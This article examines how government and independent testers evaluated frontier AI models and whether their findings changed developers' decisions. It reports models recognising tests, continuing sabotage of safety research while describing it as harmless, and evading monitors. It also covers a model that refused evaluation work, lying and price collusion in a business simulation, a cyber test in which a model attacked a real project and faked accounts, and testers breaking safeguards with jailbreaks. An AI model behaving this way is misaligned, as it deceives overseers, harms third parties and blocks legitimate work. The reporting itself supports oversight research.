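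Opus 4.6's refusals affected research that safety testers need. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model refused to help make test prompts more realistic, on the grounds that this would undermine safety evaluations. Refusing openly is much less dangerous than agreeing and then deliberately doing the work badly, so this finding was less serious than the deception Apollo reported in Opus 4.

### Apollo declines to assess Opus 4.6

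Apollo got an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second one two days later. According to its joint statement with Anthropic, preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model said it was being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Apollo expected these to take a long time, so it gave no formal assessment. The two companies wrote that the testing should not count as evidence either way. Anthropic had published the system card by 6 February.

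Lack of time and evaluation awareness were therefore a single problem, because the tests Apollo could run in a few days no longer worked well on this model, and it could not build better ones in the time left. It is less clear whether Anthropic would have waited. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a critical review of the card, takes the statement to mean that Apollo did not get enough time. The review also objects that AISI's three days allowed only limited automated tests, and raises the concern that Anthropic may welcome outside testing only if it can be done in that short a time.

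Another critique, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, objects that Anthropic treated Apollo's failure to reach a result as a "Non-Event" when it should have been an urgent warning. Anthropic did print the statement in full and said it wanted to work with outside partners on the problem. But it released the model without the assessment, and the episode did not affect its conclusions. Apollo's main contribution was its candor. It could have truthfully reported only that it had found nothing egregious, and many readers would have taken that as a pass.

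People also disagree about how serious a problem it is that models recognise tests. The review quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who argues that models do so because testers keep reusing the same language and components. AISI's work partly supports him, because better simulation removed much of the models' awareness of being tested, but not the part that comes from the task.

AISI's figures for Opus 4.6 also show why counting a model's remarks is a poor measure of what it has noticed. The table gives the share of runs in which each model said unprompted that it might be in a test. The figures come from Anthropic's system cards and from Souly and colleagues. A dash means the sources give no figure, and where there are two figures, the second is for models that reasoned before answering.

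| Tests | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, before Sonnet 4.5's release | 22% | 58% | – | – |
| AISI, before Sonnet 4.5's release | 1.6% | 16.6% | – | – |
| AISI's case study | – | 26.5% / 36.3% | 12.7% / 17.1% | – |
| AISI, before Opus 4.6's release | – | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The figures for Sonnet 4.5 run from 11% to 58%, depending on who tested it and how, so only comparisons within a row mean much. In the last row, Opus 4.6 remarked on being tested far less often than the other models. But when AISI showed the models a single test session and asked them about it directly, Opus 4.6 identified it as a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 15% for Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 was better at recognising tests even though it mentioned them less, so the drop in such remarks that Apollo saw in GPT-5.6 Sol may be no more reassuring.

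Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about Opus 4.6 in its own analysis, which also found a good deal of unspoken awareness of being tested. It wrote that AISI's findings "largely corroborate" this analysis. Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal signals associated with being tested, an experiment that testers without access to those internals cannot run. According to a passage from the system card quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, the model became modestly more willing to go along with misuse and harmful instructions. This may mean that the model behaves a little worse when it doesn't suspect a test, or that asking "is this a test?" is part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also ask this with real users.

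Anthropic's own assessment was also far larger than either outside test. An automated auditor carried out about 2,400 investigations of each model, and the company also examined training data and pilot use. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.5, though the newer model was better at carrying out a hidden side task without alerting a monitor and sometimes took risky actions without asking the user.

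One of the more striking results came from an outside firm's test of ability. Andon Labs runs a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year. Opus 4.6 earned a record score, partly by colluding on prices, misleading other players and lying to customers about refunds, though its instructions told it to "do what it takes" to maximise profits. Anthropic responded by warning developers to be more careful with such instructions than they had been with earlier models. This was a shallow change because it left the model as it was, but it seems to have come directly from Andon's report.

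### Sabotage that a model did not start

By April 2026, AISI had expanded its research-sabotage tests to 297 scenarios. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports results for pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, and for Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the four began to sabotage research unprompted. The two newest almost never refused to help, continuing the improvement AISI had measured in Opus 4.6.

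AISI also added a new kind of test. It gave each model the record of a task in which an AI had already begun to sabotage the research, presented that record as the model's own earlier work, and checked whether the model would correct the problem or continue. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

In cases where a model continued and the record included reasoning about sabotage, AISI checked whether the model's private reasoning matched what it told the user. Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless in 65% of these cases, compared with between 5% and 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI did not know why. The 65% figure applies only to a small share of the tests, but this kind of misleading behaviour would make real sabotage hard to catch.

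How worrying this is depends on how often a model would be in this position. AISI acknowledges that it may never happen in real use, but points out that companies run several models together, and one could take over a job that another had started to sabotage. Models that continue sabotage might also be more likely to start it in untested situations, though AISI says this link is unclear.

Anthropic had used a similar method a year earlier. It told Opus 4 that the model had already escaped from the company's servers, and found that the model usually carried on. Anthropic thought the model was too deferential and treated its own earlier actions like instructions from a user. AISI applied the idea to safety research, compared four models, and measured whether they hid what they were doing. Its figures for Mythos Preview therefore look like new information, although Anthropic may have had similar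 results of its own. Opus 4.7 did better, but that doesn't show that Anthropic acted on AISI's figures.

In its own account of Mythos Preview, Anthropic stressed a different concern, that the model sometimes takes worrying actions to get around obstacles to finishing a task. The company also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant risks yet, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for much more capable models.

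AISI also found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, according to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the Norwegian research institute Simula. The ratio is hard to interpret without the older versions' rate, since seven times a very low rate is still low. Anthropic published the finding and continued to rate the alignment risk as low.

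AISI could not check before the next launch whether the trend had continued. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before its September release.

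## What the UK and US government institutes contributed

Anthropic lost something by releasing Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests only if a government institute can do things that Anthropic's staff, METR and Apollo cannot. One possible advantage is access to secret knowledge. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to build a weapon and where they get stuck. A tester who knows this can check whether a model would help them past that step. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic credits government testers with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how).

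Governments can also compare companies. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 leading models. METR can make similar comparisons for AI research, but AISI's also cover biology, chemistry, hacking and safeguards. The public sees these comparisons in less detail. AISI wants to show trends without comparing particular models or developers, so it omits company names from its safeguard results.

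AISI can also afford experiments with people. Bloomberg described it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*), whereas CAISI has $10 million a year. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about one in three of the AI group would have. Developers also run human studies, but a company studying its own product has more reason to hope for a small effect.

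Neither institute tests by right. Both work under voluntary agreements, so a developer can say no, and so, in practice, can the White House.

### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said the institute planned to work with its British partner to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The two institutes' first joint test was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that October.

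US AISI and UK AISI had access to the model for what they called a limited period. Staff ran draft versions of their tests on practice tasks, found and fixed faults that might hold the model back, and then ran the full tests. The two institutes worked separately in four domains but helped each other with methods and interpretation.

| Domain | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | LAB-Bench, multiple-choice questions on practical research | Findings not published |
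| Hacking | Cybench, a set of security challenges | Public and private tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and planning attacks |
| Software and AI development | MLAgentBench, machine-learning tasks | Agent tasks in software, AI development and general reasoning |
| Safeguards | HarmBench, a set of harmful requests | Known attacks, including attacks on agents |

The institutes compared the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the previous version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. Two of these older models had been on the market for months, so they gave some idea of what the public could already do with AI. But the testers had tuned their agent software to the two Claude models. This made them less likely to underestimate the new model, but it also made a small lead over an OpenAI model weak evidence that the new model was more capable.

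In the US institute's biology tests without tools, the model scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With software tools, it beat both the experts and the comparison models at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences.

There is no public sign that any of this changed Anthropic's conclusions. The institutes shared initial findings with the company before the release, but said they were not judging whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release." They measured the model's abilities and did not set out to check whether it crossed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds.

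The American half was also unlikely to teach Anthropic much, because other researchers had already published all four datasets and Anthropic could have run them itself. AISI's private hacking tasks and its biology tests, where a government's special knowledge should matter most, were more likely to reveal something new. AISI didn't publish the biology results, so outsiders can't tell whether those tests did. The public got a detailed technical report by people who did not work for Anthropic, with methods that others could criticise.

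The institutes repeated the exercise with o1 that December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* again gives an overview and a snapshot of findings in each domain. These early tests were probably most useful as practice for the institutes and the companies.

### Finding weaknesses and repairing them

By 2025 both institutes were also attacking developers' safeguards and reporting their findings to the developers. This work is the strongest evidence that government testing has practical effects, because the developers describe specific fixes.

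OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers two projects. In one, CAISI looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users on a computer. In the other, AISI attacked the safeguards that stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. For Anthropic, both institutes tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, a system that looks for and blocks attempts to get harmful help from a model.

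| Tester and developer | Weaknesses reported | Time to repair | Changes the developer describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, OpenAI | 2 | Within one business day | Fixed the attacks |
| AISI, OpenAI | More than a dozen detailed reports | Not given | Product fixes, better enforcement of policy, further training of classifiers |
| CAISI and AISI, Anthropic | "A range," with five examples | Not given | Patches, better detection, a restructured safeguard architecture |

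The two vulnerabilities CAISI found could, under certain circumstances, have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. Its staff first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker and learned otherwise only through further analysis, which a tester with only a few days might well have skipped.

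OpenAI calls both vulnerabilities novel, and its quick reaction suggests that it had not knowingly left them unfixed. Before the launch, however, CAISI had only studied how ChatGPT Agent was built. It made this contribution by attacking the system after release, so customers were exposed until OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities.

AISI's work with OpenAI began before release, in May 2025, and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. The two met about once a week. OpenAI gave AISI safeguard-free versions of its models, its internal policies on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

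Real attackers have none of this help, and OpenAI acknowledges that they would have had much more trouble finding some of the failures AISI found. Some of AISI's reports therefore matter more than others. OpenAI says only that "some" of the reports led to each kind of change, so the number of repairs is unknown.

According to OpenAI, AISI believes the safeguards became substantially stronger during the project. By the end, finding an attack that worked across many kinds of request took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. An ordinary user who tried it would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

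Anthropic does not give a total or repair times, but it describes the most far-reaching change. After government testers defeated its safeguards with one sophisticated attack, the company "fundamentally" restructured the system to address the whole class of weakness rather than patching the single hole. Companies do not usually volunteer that outsiders made them redesign something. Anthropic had given the testers early prototypes, unprotected models, lists of known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores, and the teams were in touch daily at critical times.

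Without the institutes, other testers would probably have found some of the simpler weaknesses before long. OpenAI counts more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards, by its own staff and by outsiders. Anthropic pays members of the public to report weaknesses. It says this brings in many varied reports, but that specialist teams are better at complex and subtle attacks. Other testers seem less likely to have found the attack that forced Anthropic's redesign, or to have matched CAISI's demonstration, which needed people who understood both AI models and conventional hacking.

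The public evidence comes almost entirely from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on the same day in September 2025. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) are short statements that refer readers to those accounts. The NIST statement also attributes "concrete security improvements" to CAISI's work. All four organisations wanted the collaboration to look successful, and none published the vulnerability reports themselves. It is reasonable to withhold instructions for attacking a product, but publishing dates and the number of repairs would reveal little that attackers could use.

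None of the accounts mentions a delayed launch or a revised risk conclusion. They include good examples of AISI helping companies to strengthen safeguards, as the UK government says it does, but no examples of AISI's findings informing deployment decisions, which the government also claims.

### How much of the improvement is AISI's?

UK AISI has also measured how much effort it takes to defeat safeguards, comparing two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find an attack that reliably got the first system to answer forbidden questions about biology. Finding one for the second system took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

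The figure rests on only two systems. AISI does not name them, so they may come from different companies, and the second developer may always have been more careful than the first. The ten-minute result also depended on a weakness that was already public. If the first developer had fixed it, the starting figure might have been hours and the increase much smaller. Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended areas. AISI found much less progress in other areas and in some other systems, a few of which could still be broken with basic, widely available attacks.

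For every system it has tested, AISI has eventually found an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. The answers it extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Seven hours is not long for a determined expert, but AISI expects that a novice would need far longer, and a company is more likely to notice somebody who keeps trying.

AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of defence that several companies added. These include new kinds of safety training (such as OpenAI's), real-time monitoring (such as Anthropic's classifiers), and more work on finding and quickly repairing weaknesses. The companies built the training and monitoring themselves. AISI contributed directly to the repairs, and its attacks on early versions of Anthropic's classifiers influenced their design.

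Using data from a public competition, AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in ability account for about a tenth of the differences in resistance). AISI concludes that strong safeguards come mostly from the effort and money that developers put into them. This makes it more plausible that fixing flaws in safeguards matters, but it doesn't show who found the flaws.

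The pattern of progress also does not show whether AISI's reports made a difference. AISI's work with OpenAI concentrated on biological misuse, and AISI saw significant progress there, as one would expect if its reports had helped. But the companies were also spending heavily on their own biological safeguards, for the same reasons they wanted AISI's help there, so progress would probably have been fastest in biology even without AISI.

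It seems fair to credit AISI with some of the improvement at OpenAI and Anthropic, but impossible to say how much. A developer could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how long AISI took to defeat each successive prototype, what was fixed in between, and who suggested each fix. AISI could also report how long it takes to defeat the safeguards of companies it does not work with. At present, AISI helps improve the safeguards and is also the main public source on how much they have improved.

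### An accident in AISI's own tests

Government testing can also cause harm. In July 2026 AISI discovered that models had acted against real people and organisations during its hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally available models, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended limits of the test.

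UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. It has since tightened the security and monitoring of its tests and no longer leaves internet access on by default.

The accident supports the developers' worry that outside testers add risk, although Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed break-ins during cybersecurity tests of their own models days before AISI published its report. The accident also showed that a model would invent supporters to win an argument with a stranger, which a score on a hacking test would not reveal. Both AISI and Anthropic investigated why it happened. But this was an inefficient way to learn about the behavior, and a sealed test environment with simulated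 people might have shown the same tendency without involving anyone real.

### Washington's secret tests

While AISI was publishing more, the work of its US counterpart, CAISI, was becoming harder to see. If the reports behind Senator Budd's letter of June 2026 were right, CAISI could no longer publish its findings. It might still find weaknesses and help companies fix them, but the public would have to rely on the companies to disclose this.

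In the same month, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary tests of AI models' hacking ability. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies write a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model's first release to selected "trusted partners."

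Thirty days is about 21 working days, more than almost any outside tester is known to have had before a release. With that much time and their extensive knowledge of hacking, the agencies could learn more about a model's abilities than METR or AISI usually can. The Federation complains that the NSA's director both approves the standard and judges who meets it, with no independent expert in a position to catch mistakes. It suggests that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, should check the assessments.

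The White House finished working out the tests in August, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). An official gave no immediate details of what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. CBS News reported that the administration had still not published the framework by 10 September. Without seeing it, outsiders can't tell whether passing the tests shows anything.

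OpenAI wants Congress to strengthen CAISI so that the federal government can lead the testing of the most advanced AI systems. It argues that no state can match the federal government's expertise, resources and access. The argument is reasonable, but it also serves OpenAI's interests, because the company would rather have one national set of rules than many state laws.

### The dispute over AISI's access

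Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time with Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Ticong, citing the *Financial Times*, reported concern within the British government and AISI.

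Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took this to mean that AISI would not get to test the September models either.

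An administration official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before it shared models with partners. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) repeats this explanation. The explanation makes some sense for a model that is very good at hacking, since anyone with early access can look for vulnerabilities in American networks. The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested early versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 that spring, so either the policy was new or American agencies had previously finished in time for AISI to test the models too.

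Anthropic may have refused because the White House asked it to, rather than to avoid an awkward tester. Its decision to let METR, an American nonprofit, test both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 supports the first explanation. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request, and Anthropic declined to comment. The date of the White House's first request isn't publicly known.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the restriction. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as a softer American stance on international safety work. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and adds that it also restored access to Google DeepMind's unreleased models.

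The system card that Anthropic published with its next major model on 9 November again has a section on AISI's testing (reviewed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), which suggests that the reversal had some effect. If AISI got the model only after the reversal became public, it had about four weeks at most to test it. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the evidence that access has resumed comes from the press reports.

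AISI seems to have been testing Anthropic's unreleased models again by early November 2026. But its access now visibly depends on both the developer and the US government, and either could withdraw it before the next release without breaking any law.

### The cost of leaving AISI out

AISI's absence in September offers a rough natural test of its value. Anthropic still released Mythos 5.1 and reached conclusions about every major risk. The company would presumably have waited if it regarded AISI's tests as essential, and in that sense the episode supports the sceptics.

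Other outside testers filled only part of the gap. METR tested Mythos 5.1 under an agreement that covered AI research ability. AISI would probably have repeated its tests for sabotage of safety research, which had given worrying results for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic had its own tests of the new model's behaviour, but readers of the system card could not tell whether the results on AISI's measure had gone up or down.

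AISI could also have attacked the safeguards. Anthropic said the model had the strongest hacking abilities of any it had released. For the public version, Fable 5.1, the company reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak," and it set the filters cautiously enough to block some harmless requests. AISI had defeated every system it had tested up to late 2025, so it would probably have found some weakness, though not necessarily a critical one.

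There is no public evidence that a fault AISI would have caught went on to hurt anyone. But the restriction was public for less than six weeks and affected only a handful of models, so the lack of evidence doesn't show much. If AISI finds something important in one model out of three, there is a 44% chance (two-thirds squared) that it would have found nothing important in either Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5. American agencies may also have tested the same models in secret and reported the same problems, which would hide the effect of losing AISI's testing.

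The clearest loss was Britain's. AISI exists partly to tell the British government what AI will soon be able to do, and the first users of Mythos 5.1 were all American organisations. British officials responsible for protecting hospitals, banks and power stations had neither the model nor their own institute's assessment of what attackers might soon be able to do. Anthropic's system card could not replace that assessment, because Anthropic could not draw on what British intelligence knows about the country's weak points.

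Now that its access has apparently resumed, AISI could get a better measure of its value by running its usual tests on Mythos 5.1 and comparing the results with what Anthropic published in September. Any serious fault that only AISI found would be one Anthropic had missed when it had to test the model without AISI.

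## Whether outside review changed developers' risk conclusions

If AISI did find such a fault, the developer would still have to judge how much it raised the overall risk. It makes that judgement in its risk report, which combines test results with records of how staff use the model and facts about its safeguards. An outsider can review this reasoning without running any tests.

In the section on misaligned models in its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues in a series of numbered claims that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the misbehaviour it knows about would do little expected harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. It then argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the remaining problems. A reviewer could accept every test result in the report and still reject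 one of the steps in this argument.

An error in one step of a risk estimate can change the result several-fold, and a reviewer can find it without testing the model. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 4% chance that its model has a dangerous hidden goal and a 10% chance that its safeguards would fail to stop such a model, which multiply to a risk of 0.4%. If the 10% comes from trials with ordinary models, it may be far too low, because a model that has hidden its goal through months of testing may also be good at getting past monitors. If the safeguards would fail half the time against that kind of model, the risk is 2%, five times the developer's figure.

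### The recommendations on gpt-oss

OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to be as good at biology and hacking as it could, to find out how dangerous the model could become once anyone could download and retrain it. OpenAI claimed that even this version stayed below the High level in its Preparedness Framework. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the model's release in August 2025.

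By OpenAI's count, the reviewers made 22 recommendations, and it adopted 11 and declined the rest. It adopted nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent but only two of the other ten, so it seems to have taken their priorities seriously.

Some of the advice implied that OpenAI might be underestimating what a criminal could do with the model. OpenAI added training data on troubleshooting laboratory procedures, ran a new test of that skill, updated an old virology test and tried stronger scaffolds. A reviewer had also questioned whether another laboratory test, ProtocolQA, was a good guide to real troubleshooting, but OpenAI declined to drop it. That October, METR published its own account of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up.

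OpenAI reached the same conclusion, but with better evidence. The reviewers had asked for a harder test, OpenAI ran a somewhat harder one, and the model still fell short of the threshold.

### Two reports on sabotage

Anthropic's sabotage reports assess the risk that a model, acting on its own initiative, does something that later contributes to a catastrophe. Anthropic claimed in its pilot report that this risk was "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It also claimed that this conclusion would hold for future models within a stated range, so a mistake in the argument could have carried over to those models.

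METR read drafts of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, including an unredacted one, along with other material from the company. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk, though one disagreement slightly reduced its confidence, and it recommended some improvements. Anthropic may have improved the drafts in response to METR's questions, but it did not change its conclusion. METR thought the exercise came much closer than earlier work to the scrutiny it wanted, but warned that the methods used would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

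METR had stronger objections to the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic relied heavily on its alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits for bad behaviour. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

This suspicion follows the reasoning biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose Anthropic finds 20 kinds of misbehaviour and an outsider, searching separately, finds five, four of which are already on Anthropic's list. Anthropic has then found four-fifths of what the outsider found. If it found the same share of everything, there are about 25 kinds in all, including about four that neither has found. The true number is probably higher, because behaviour that one searcher finds hard to spot is likely to be hard for the other too. These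 numbers are invented, and METR published no such estimate, but the example shows why even minor omissions can help indicate how much both searches missed.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model.

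Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it, so METR reviewed both versions and advised readers to rely on its review of the earlier one. For the later review, METR (2026) also used its own measurement of the model's time horizon, early results from unreleased tests, and non-public evidence from Anthropic. A reviewer with its own test results can notice when the developer's argument doesn't fit them.

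Anthropic changed the text of the report but not its conclusion. METR's objection about evaluation awareness may have had a more lasting effect. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. That can't be attributed entirely to METR, because Anthropic's own staff had already found that Opus 4.6 could be aware of being tested without saying so.

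### A sound conclusion from poor evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model.

METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few participants and its questions offered too few answer options. METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey, and its own earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as a negative.

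The miscounted answer probably mattered less than the size of the survey. If all 20 people in a hypothetical survey answer no, the 95% upper bound on the share of staff who would answer yes is about 14%. If only 19 of them answer, all no, the bound rises to just under 15%. But a reader who learns of such a mistake has reason to wonder about the figures that no outsider checked.

METR's more serious objection was that Anthropic's reasoning focused on whether a model could fully automate research and overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before then. A company could face many of the same dangers while it still employed all its researchers, because models would improve faster than people could study them.

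METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone. It agreed only because other evidence had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do research in some key fields, and there were no public reports of it automating any.

Opus 4.6 was probably far enough from automating research that even a poor argument would have led to the right conclusion. If Anthropic had used the same argument for a much more capable model, it could have reached the same conclusion and been wrong.

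Between the two versions of METR's review, Anthropic corrected how it presented its evidence. In the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR no longer objected to the presentation but still thought the evidence inadequate. Much of the evidence, including Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration, was not public. METR had seen some of this non-public evidence through other work with the company.

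METR had also recommended that Anthropic report more evidence that can reveal acceleration early. The August report gave such indicators and included a revised threshold for automated research. These changes appear to respond to METR, but Anthropic may have made them anyway. It had already clarified the threshold in April, a month before METR published its review, after readers it did not name pointed out that the wording was unclear. The earlier wording also concerned a doubling of the rate of progress, so Anthropic would eventually have needed early indicators.

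### The disputed factor of two

METR reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did fairly light work for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They made small changes to their own wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments, but say that none of their conclusions changed.

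METR had far more access when it reviewed the part on automated research, as part of a larger study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

The dispute was about one condition in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, that progress has doubled. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, this means that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic can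 cross the threshold before the doubling has been measured, because it is enough for the company to "observe or expect" these conditions.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. It thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

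METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." If the error in that estimate followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above two, which supports METR's suggestion. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would reduce that chance, but "not yet" still conveys much more certainty than the private figures justified.

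In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the last day the report covered, was low. But METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. METR objected that Anthropic's public wording had hidden how close the call was.

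### What METR found in October

On the same day, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing in October. From 12 August to 29 October, it had interviewed staff and studied benchmark scores and training records for the company's unreleased models. It had not asked to use the models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applied to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and the result is easy to grade. Some press coverage, including AP (2026), left out that qualification and reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

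The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. After October 2025 the index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Even with additional evidence that it could not publish because of Anthropic's redactions, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

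METR then estimated how much of the speed-up came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Other causes unrelated to AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was the biggest factor. METR estimated that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase, though it called this figure subjective. On that estimate, if the pace of progress had doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.8. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share.

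These results don't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. METR's baseline included a fairly slow period before late 2025, which may make the later progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with its fastest sustained progress made without much help from AI, and that rate is harder to double. On the other hand, the threshold requires AI to account for only a substantial part of the doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

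In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, far more than a twofold speedup. METR considered this very loose evidence, but Cotra explains why the two figures could both be roughly right.

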